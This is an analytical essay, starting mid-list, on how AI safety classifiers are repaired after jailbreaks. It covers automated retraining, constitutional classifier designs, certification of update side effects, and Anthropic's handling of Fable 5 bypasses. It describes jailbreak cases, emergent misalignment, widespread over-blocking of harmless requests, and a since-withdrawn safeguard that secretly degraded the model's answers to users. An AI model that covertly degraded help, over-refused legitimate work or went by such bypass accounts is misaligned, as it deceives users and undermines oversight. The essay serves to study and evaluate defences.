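2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples in five hours. Half are harmless but share the attack's style or topic, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style or topic itself.
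3. Over three hours, the system removes faulty examples and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. The system retrains the classifier from its base model on the data kept from every round so far. This takes about six hours on eight high-end Nvidia processors.
5. The new version can go live if it scores at least 95 on F1 for the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A near miss gets about eight hours of corrective training. After two failures, staff take over.

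A repair took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

Results for two of the threats show why a repair needs both error rates:

| Threat | | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
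| Help with gambling | Original classifier | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| | After the repair | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original classifier | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| | After the repair | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The gambling repair made the classifier catch far more harmful requests. On role-play, the classifier already caught nearly all harmful requests before repair, but only by also blocking two thirds of the harmless ones. A benchmark that measured only attack success would therefore have shown almost no improvement on role-play.

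Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the same threats. It never adapted to two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary and its detector didn't flag it. For one kind, false claims about territorial sovereignty, its F1 score was 18.8, compared with about 99 for Sangfor's repaired classifier. Faster retraining would not help, because a system that retrains only when text looks unusual will miss failures like these.

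Sangfor's main tests come from its own customers' traffic, so the scores could partly reflect the classifier's familiarity with that traffic. That explanation is less likely because the final classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that weren't in its training data. The repair times need more caution because they start when staff look at a threat, not when the first attack gets through, and the hours reported for each step don't include the release review. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so the experiment doesn't cover attacks that build up over a long conversation. Anthropic's biology update took weeks rather than hours, but it also involved new rules.

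### When more examples aren't enough

Anthropic made larger repairs to its constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The company expanded the rules on harmless content, generated more varied examples and reset the thresholds, and refusals fell to about 1.7%. A version limited to chemical weapons increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of attacks of kinds that were not in its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%.

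Later testing showed that the classifiers could not recognise an answer that looked harmful only alongside its question, because one classifier read the question and another read the answer. More training examples wouldn't have given them the missing context. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads both, then reduced the computation the new design needs in two further steps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems. It reports their computation relative to the older classifiers, not to the protected model.

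| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

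A serious weakness here means a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The cost saving is large and easy to believe, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain because the last design's rate is based on the discovery of one serious weakness. A second would have made its rate higher than that of either design directly above it. Anthropic also changed the rewards and the test questions during the series.

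The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some faults are in the software around the classifier, and retraining the classifier wouldn't fix them. During tests of the 2025 prototype, an error in that software let it keep sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this error, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

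### Getting a repair into service

A repaired classifier protects nobody until the developer releases it, and a bad release can block large numbers of legitimate users. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco handles this for the filters it sells. Their system collects reports of new attacks every night and gives each a priority from 0 to 5:

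P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source, and E the ease of implementation. E combines how easily someone could use the attack with how easily Cisco could write a rule or get training data to defend against it. A threat can rank higher partly because it is easy to fix, which is efficient but differs from ranking threats by the harm they could do.

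For the fastest response, analysts write a signature, a rule that matches patterns in the text. They run it on a large store of past prompts to see what it would newly block, then release it gradually. A signature has predictable effects but doesn't generalise well, much like the regex method in RapidResponseBench. It provides protection while the company retrains its learned detectors, which recognise more variations but can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. Releasing a retrained detector takes several days to weeks.

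Cisco never edits a version that is already running. It installs each new version beside the old one, so it can move customers gradually and return them to the old version if something goes wrong. Keeping every component of a version constant also makes comparisons easier, because any difference in results between two versions must come from the components that differ. Each signature release has its own identifier, so the company can later establish which rules were in force on a given day. However, customers may be on different versions during a release, so an outsider who finds that an attack still works may have tested an account that hasn't received the repair yet.

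Before customers rely on a new version, Cisco can run it in shadow deployment. The new version processes live traffic and Cisco records what it would have blocked, but only the old version acts. Anthropic tested the last design in its series this way for a month from December 2025, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from that trial. Shadow deployment gives a good estimate of how often a filter will interrupt users. It is a much weaker test of resistance to attack, because attackers never encounter the new filter and have no reason to change their methods.

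Swanda and colleagues say that use in production has validated the system, but they give no block rates, false-positive rates or repair times. Their paper usefully describes careful release practice but doesn't measure how well it works.

### Attackers and companies outside the experiment

The researchers chose the altered attacks in RapidResponseBench in advance, whereas real attackers can try a repaired system, see what fails and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know the repair method might also design attacks around its weaknesses. The factor of 15 therefore measures protection against a fixed set of variations and doesn't predict the success rate after attackers have had time to respond.

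The benchmark also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Suppose an attack circulates for ten days before anyone notices it, and the repair then takes 16 hours. Halving the repair time would shorten the exposure by about 3%, while noticing the attack a day sooner would shorten it by about 9%. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content has a similar delay, because it alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar conversations. This delay may be acceptable for gambling advice, but Peng and colleagues note that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm.

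An experiment also cannot show what a company does with the method. Anthropic helped fund the 2024 work, and its first paper on constitutional classifiers named rapid response as a possible additional defence. The company has therefore known of a promising way to repair its filters since at least January 2025. To find out whether it repaired a particular fault, an outsider needs evidence about that fault and about the version that users received afterwards.

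## Testing whether an update changed only what was declared

Sangfor checks that a repaired classifier still catches the threats from earlier rounds before releasing it. But a repair can change behaviour that nobody thought to check. A model uses the same weights for every request, so training that adjusts them for one kind of question can also alter its answers to others.

### Side effects of narrow changes

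The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also became misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

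*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before the extra training. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment. These results are good evidence for one mechanism, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as contested.

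Repairs to safeguards have side effects too. *PatchBench* (2026) tested repairs that adjust a model's internal activity so that the model refuses a harmful request it had answered. The repairs that worked best on similar harmful requests often made the model refuse harmless ones on nearby topics. On one small Qwen model, the most aggressive method scored 3.1 points higher than a more selective method on harmful requests, but 27.4 points lower on harmless ones.

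Changing only the written instructions can also have unintended effects. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), edits to an agent's instructions fixed the intended tasks but broke unrelated ones. Overall accuracy stopped rising because the gains and losses cancelled out.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose an update corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 but makes 50 previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, although 110 answers have switched between right and wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such new errors negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many updates to language models, and more of them when the overall improvement was small.

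### Declaring the change before training

In the preprint *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a way to check for side effects. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer specifies the inputs on which it intends to change the model's behaviour, such as all medical questions. This region is the declared change envelope, E.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the specification. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one word of the text produces a different code. The developer therefore can't quietly redraw the region later to fit the result.
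3. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same traffic and compares their decisions. Users still receive only the old model's answers, as in Cisco's shadow deployments.
4. Every changed decision outside the region counts as leakage.

The leakage rate is the probability that a decision changed, given that the input was outside the region:

λ(E) = P(decision changed | input outside E)

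The developer can measure leakage on ordinary, unlabelled traffic, because it is only comparing two models and doesn't need to know the correct answers.

Leakage is different from the total rate of change, φ, which also includes the changes the developer wanted:

φ = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

Here m is the share of traffic inside the region, λ_in is the share of decisions that changed inside it, and λ is the leakage rate. The total rate of change is the average of the rates inside and outside the region, weighted by their shares of traffic.

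In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a model to file science and technology news under Business. The declared region was news classification, which made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of decisions there. Changes in that region therefore made up about 2.1% of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237). Under a 2% limit on total change, the update would have failed even if no decisions outside the region had changed.

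A looser limit on the total share of decisions changed is not a good solution either. A 5% limit would accept the update if it had no leakage, but it would also accept an update that changed nothing inside the region and 5.4% of the decisions outside it. The actual update changed 21.8% of the decisions outside the region. In total, it changed about 22% of decisions, and only about a tenth of those were inside the region.

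A test of whether two models differ at all would reject every useful update. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, instead tests whether an update has made a model worse. If both models give the same answer, neither can be more accurate on that question, so people need to label only the disagreements. In his experiments, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic uniformly. But an update that spoils as many legal answers as it corrects can pass this test, while a leakage test would count all of those changes.

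Regulators in the European Union and the United States already accept some changes that developers specify in advance. Usama and Qadir's method could give those regulators evidence about whether a developer kept to its specification.

### A test that allows continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test is unreliable if the developer watches the comparison as traffic comes in and stops once the result is clear, because every look is another chance for a lucky result. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage exactly at a 2% limit, which should not pass, and recomputed an ordinary test after every five requests. The test wrongly passed 33% of the updates, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

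Their own test keeps to the chosen error rate however often the developer looks and whenever it stops. The formula is simplest when the developer has compared t requests from outside the region and found no changed decisions. The update then passes as soon as

(t + 1) × (1 − ε)^t ≤ α

where ε is the limit on leakage and α is the accepted error rate. The term (1 − ε)^t is the chance of seeing no changes in t requests if leakage is exactly at the limit. The factor t + 1 is the cost of not assuming anything in advance about how much the update leaks.

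With a 5% limit and a 5% error rate, the left side is 0.0503 after 157 requests and 0.0481 after 158, so the developer needs 158. A test of fixed size doesn't have the factor t + 1, so it needs only 59 requests (0.95^58 is 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is 0.0485). But 59 is valid only if the developer chose it beforehand and checks the results once. If a changed decision turns up among the 59, the developer can't keep adding requests until the result improves.

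Usama and Qadir also give a version for developers who fix the limit in advance. It needs 68 requests in this example and still allows continuous checking, so most of the difference between 59 and 158 requests comes from leaving the limit open.

Any leakage increases the number of requests the test needs. With a 2% limit, the main test needs 451 requests if it finds no changes, but in simulations it needed a median of 2,340 when the true leakage was 1%. The requests must also be a random sample of traffic that the developer didn't use to train or choose the update.

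All these tests require evidence that leakage is below the limit. A developer might instead release an update unless a test finds a problem, but that rule is much weaker. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated an update that was slightly worse than the permitted limit in one of 32 categories of request. The update passed in 99.7% of trials under the weaker rule, but in only 2.6% under a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every category. Under the weaker rule, a developer can make a bad update more likely to pass by collecting less data.

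### How far real updates leak

Usama and Qadir trained updates for models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Their main traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and a model's decision was the answer letter it preferred. Most updates used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. Two models from the middle of the size range give a good picture of the results:

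| Model | Update | Leakage, plain training | Changed decisions that were in scope | Leakage, anchored training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical questions | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| | Legal questions | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| | News filing rule | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| | Legal questions | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| | News filing rule | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

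Across repeated runs, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by plain updates of these kinds were inside the declared region. For the medical and legal updates, this was hard to detect from accuracy. The medical update on Qwen raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, and another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

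The news rule leaked most, partly because of an accidental pattern in the training data. Business was always option C and Science/Technology always option D, and the model learned to prefer the letter C on unrelated questions too. Shuffling the options kept the intended change and reduced leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still above a 5% limit.

Anchoring brought leakage down further. During training, the developer also shows both models a sample of ordinary prompts and penalises the new model when its answer probabilities move away from the old model's:

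training loss = loss on the new task + β × divergence from the old model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Like the leakage test, anchoring doesn't require correct answers for the ordinary prompts.

Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely tracked how far the answer probabilities had moved on questions outside the region (rank correlation 0.94). Anchoring works better than the usual remedies because it controls this movement directly. For example, scaling the news update on Qwen down to a quarter of its size reduced leakage to 4.4%, but also reduced the intended effect from 83 points to 36. With anchoring, leakage was 1.6% and the full effect remained.

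No plain LoRA update passed the test at a 5% limit. With a suitable β, the anchored medical, legal and news updates all passed on both models, after 200 to 1,750 questions from outside the region. The medical update on Llama required a stronger penalty than the one in the table. The results also held on questions the researchers had set aside until the end.

Anchoring can reduce the intended improvement, and it doesn't always prevent enough leakage. On a larger set of medical questions, the plain update improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also reduced leakage on a Mistral model, but not enough for its updates to pass in most orderings of the test questions. The ordinary prompts also need to have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on general chat text barely reduced leakage on multiple-choice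 questions.

### The noise floor

Some decisions change even if the developer hasn't updated anything. Servers process requests in groups called batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they calculate, a different order can give a slightly different result, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. That difference can change a decision even when the developer has switched off random sampling.

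These differences usually have no effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they matter mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. But if two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Long answers have more places where this can happen.

Usama and Qadir measured the noise by running each unchanged model again with different batches. The resulting rate of change is the noise floor, and a certificate can't set a limit below it.

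| Output | Unchanged model, new batches | Plain updates | Anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | 0.7–0.9% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Final answers to maths problems | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answers | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 10–26% |
| Open-ended chat | 11–21% | 40–51% | 23–36% |

Another language model judged whether the substance of factual answers and chat replies had changed. The anchored updates in the table used multiple-choice prompts for anchoring. The maths and factual rows cover only the medical and news updates.

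On open-ended chat, neither the updates nor the unchanged model could pass at a 5% or even a 10% limit. The comparison still shows that plain updates changed many more answers than noise did, but it doesn't support a certificate that nearly all answers outside the declared region stayed the same.

Developers can reduce the noise by using calculations that give the same result whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) found that these calculations slow a server substantially, which may be why companies mostly use them for debugging. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing saved calculations from earlier requests could also change answers, even when the server processed requests one at a time.

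Developers can also underestimate the floor by measuring it under the wrong conditions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes a small model that was unaffected by batch size on 512-token inputs. On 384-token inputs, batching caused small numerical changes at about half of the model's steps, except with the largest batches.

### Refusals of unsafe requests

Usama and Qadir also gave their two main models 720 unsafe prompts before and after the medical update. The update had nothing to do with refusals, but it changed 1.4–2.1% of the decisions to refuse or answer (about 10 to 15 prompts). The noise floor was 1.0% for Qwen (about 7 prompts) and 0.3% for Llama (about 2).

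Llama's changes were mostly refusals of prompts it had previously answered. Qwen's were mostly new answers in one training run and mostly new refusals in the other, so the changes did not consistently make the models less safe. Anchoring made no measurable difference, perhaps because its prompts were multiple-choice questions rather than requests that a model might refuse.

When so few decisions change, mistakes by the judge could matter a lot. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied how batching alone affects refusals in three small models. Automated scoring marked 0.51% of safety results as changed. He then reviewed 63 suspected changes by hand and considered only 17 genuine, which reduced his estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a changed decision.

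Usama and Qadir didn't check their judge against human reviewers, and an update probably changes the wording of refusals more than re-batching does. Some of the gap between 1.4–2.1% and the noise floor could therefore be scoring error. It is reasonable to conclude that an unrelated update can affect refusals slightly, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Using the test on a safeguard

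None of these experiments tested a repair to a safeguard. But the method should suit safety classifiers, because a classifier's output is a decision to block or allow. For example, Anthropic could have declared in advance that its August biology update would change only the classifier's decisions on biology questions, then tested whether its other decisions stayed nearly the same.

A certificate would not have shown outsiders whether the new biology decisions were better, because fewer false positives and more false negatives on biology would both have counted as permitted changes. An improvement outside the declared region would have counted against the update, just as a new fault would.

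Rare requests are a more serious problem for safeguards because they barely affect overall leakage. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, 100 were harmful, or 0.01% of traffic. An update could reverse the decision on every one of them and still have leakage far below 1%. Usama and Qadir saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen to give new answers to questions about 400 facts. With anchoring, overall leakage was 5.3%, but the update changed 89% of the answers to the same kind of question about other subjects. A developer therefore needs a separate test for each category that matters, including known attacks, which will hardly appear in a random sample of traffic.

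Small leaks also add up over repeated repairs. Usama and Qadir prove that the total change outside all declared regions is no larger than the sum of the leaks from each update. Twenty updates that each pass at 5% could therefore, in the worst case, change every decision outside those regions. The drift in their experiment was much smaller. After four consecutive anchored updates, 4.3% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original model's, compared with 19.0% after four plain ones. To catch slow drift, a developer could keep the original model and compare each new version with it.

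An outsider could use the published hash to confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten its declaration. The hash should also cover the leakage limit, because a developer who sets the limit after seeing the data can choose one that the update passes. Usama and Qadir left the limit out of their hash, so they had to apply a stricter test. Even with a complete declaration, the outsider would have to trust the developer's comparison or get access to both models and a random sample of real requests.

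## Developers' own accounts of safeguard changes

When a company tests its own update, the public usually learns the result from the company. Company accounts are the most detailed evidence available about particular fixes, but the company chooses which changes to describe and which figures to give. Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5 can be compared with other sources, because the US government, journalists and independent security experts described some of the same events in 2026.

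### Launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was at first available only to vetted partners. Only the safeguards separated the public model from the restricted one, so anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers could have used capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

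In its launch post, Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier blocked a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answered it and the system told the user. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, and because it averages over all users, it doesn't show how much more often people with questions about biology or chemistry were blocked.

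Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Its account is more believable because it also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to be detected before anyone used them at scale.

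### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The 319-page system card described one more safeguard, which worked differently. When the system detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it would make Fable 5's answer less useful without telling the user. The original passage is no longer in the card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it at length. Anthropic named three possible methods:

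- changing the prompt
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a certain direction
- training a small set of added weights, as in LoRA

It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that would be about 300 requests a day.

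Anthropic's reason for the limits was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected objections that critics raised within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said it was appalling to lose access, in an underhand way, to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy gave strong support to people who say that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

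Some of these objections are to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Anthropic may filter cybersecurity and biology requests openly, even if the filters frustrate users, but he considers the hidden limits the damaging part.

By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it needs time to make one robust, whereas it can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. This reasoning has some merit, because an attacker who sees every block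 learns what to change. But the same information lets honest users notice mistakes and lets outsiders count how often they happen. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have liked it to drop entirely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the change in its changelog under 11 June and lists the sections that Anthropic rewrote. This is a good record of a safeguard update, but the rewritten section omits the earlier traffic estimate. By Anthropic's reasoning, a visible safeguard is likely to catch more harmless requests than an invisible one, and the card no longer gives readers a number to check that against.

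### The export-control order

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). On 12 June the US government placed the Fable and Mythos models under export controls, effective immediately, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

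The parties disagree about how serious the fault was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic at first objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

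After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic wrote that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

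Independent experts mostly supported Anthropic. The security specialist Katie Moussouris examined third-party research on getting around Fable 5's safeguards. She told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that it showed defenders' everyday work of finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes. In an open letter, she and dozens of other practitioners asked the government to "Free Fable" and argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results.

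Moussouris's opinion is useful evidence because she read the research herself, but Anthropic gave her the research, and the article doesn't identify it as Amazon's report. AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI safeguards at the hacker conference DEF CON, criticised the order in *On Fable and Export Controls*. Its support is less independent than it looks, because it based its description of the jailbreak on Anthropic's public statement. The results from the five other companies don't seem to be public, and Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

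On balance, the evidence favours Anthropic's lower estimate of the danger. Anthropic named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government, who know what the report contains, could easily have disproved a false comparison. But people without the report can't repeat the test.

The government documented little of its own reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who supports some restrictions on exporting AI models, complained that the decision had not followed a transparent, risk-based process. A formal review might have given outsiders a second written assessment of the fault to compare with Anthropic's.

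### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Over 99% is a good result for the technique that Amazon reported, but it is little evidence about variations on that technique. In the RapidResponseBench experiments, even the best repair was much weaker against altered attacks. Anthropic gives no result for altered attacks and doesn't say how many attempts it made. If one of 100 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, while one success in 10,000 attempts would leave very little doubt that the rate is below 1%.

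The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but doesn't give a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the protection came from recognizing the attack better and how much from blocking more requests that resemble it.

Anthropic explains its classifiers by describing a range of requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. It deliberately places the classifier's boundary well inside the benign part, and calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin is minor, and Anthropic puts all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to that time in this category. On this view, the June repair mostly stopped a jailbreak from unlocking requests in the margin, to the detriment of programmers whose requests were also harmless.

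The most important outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't seem to have published a statement of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes this assessment to Anthropic. The email company Paubox reports that CAISI stress-tested the new classifiers before their release, but gives no results.

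Even if Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, it is little evidence that the repair improved the safeguards, because CAISI praised both the old and new versions. CAISI's own department had been worried enough about the old version to restrict the model. A useful statement from CAISI would give the number of attacks it tried on each version and how many succeeded.

Outsiders can't calculate the time to fix from this account, because Anthropic doesn't say when it confirmed Amazon's finding or when the new classifier was ready. The model returned nineteen days after the order, but part of that time was spent on discussions with the government. The suspension had already contained the fault on 12 June by cutting off all users' access to the model.

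For future cases, Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It also promised to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock and to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would fall far below the most severe class, so the first promise wouldn't have set a deadline for this repair.

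### Fewer blocks on biology

On 7 August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. Users had complained since the launch. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and some sessions had stopped mid-task. After the update, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to help with matters such as lab results, symptoms and some clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so professional biologists couldn't use the model for much of their research.

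The model that answered the blocked questions had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A user whose question was still blocked might therefore have received a better answer than in June, whether or not the classifier had become more accurate.

Anthropic says that the boundary moved to allow more benign requests and that the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The announcement doesn't give a false-negative rate, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. An overall rate doesn't reveal which requests get through, though a company might worry that publishing one would encourage attackers. In September, Anthropic did publish results on harmful requests for its cybersecurity classifiers.

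### Version 5.1 and the 60% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and news reports described the improvement in its cybersecurity safeguards differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks, and because Anthropic had changed what counted as a correct block.

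Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block searches in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary.

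An invented example shows how the rule change affects the figure. Suppose the old classifier intervened 100 times:

| Reason for the intervention | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Search for vulnerabilities in source code | 45 | 0 (now allowed) |
| Harmless debugging | 45 | 30 |
| Harmful request | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%, but mistakes on debugging, which both sets of rules allow, fall by only a third. The real proportions aren't public. Anthropic separately tested the classifiers on defensive work such as patching known vulnerabilities, and Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5, so the change was not only a matter of definition. Fable 5.1 still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

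Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in the new version. This figure probably refers to the August improvement, since the system card describes the biological safeguards as the same ones Anthropic deployed with Fable 5. Counting it as a second reduction of the same size would imply that about 2% of the original blocks remained (0.15 × 0.15), instead of 15%.

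For cybersecurity, but not for biology, Anthropic also reported test results for harmful requests. Its classifiers caught so many of the harmful test examples that the test can no longer show improvement. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and change its approach each time it was blocked. These are the right kinds of test for a loosened safeguard, although Anthropic chose the examples and built the attacker.

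Anthropic also hired outside testers from Trajectory Labs, who spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on tasks that required a working exploit for a known vulnerability. They didn't obtain one from Fable 5.1 alone, but reported 11 possible breaks of its safeguards. Anthropic reviewed these and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that the company's policy allows, even though four of the sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but doesn't report testing this. Readers would need the transcripts to judge whether Trajectory Labs or Anthropic classified the cases better.

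The new rule also allows some of what the June repair was meant to block. Amazon's report was mainly about getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic retrained a classifier to prevent this. Two months later, Anthropic allowed everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, and Anthropic counted both as permitted. Much of what looked like a bypass in June would therefore probably count as normal use in September. If an outsider repeated Amazon's test on Fable 5.1 and got the same answers, that would not necessarily mean the repair had failed.

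Some safeguards weakened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt or classifiers, the newer model gave unacceptable answers to 5.3% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, up from 3.1%. With the claude.ai system prompt, which API customers don't get, both models failed on about 0.5%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

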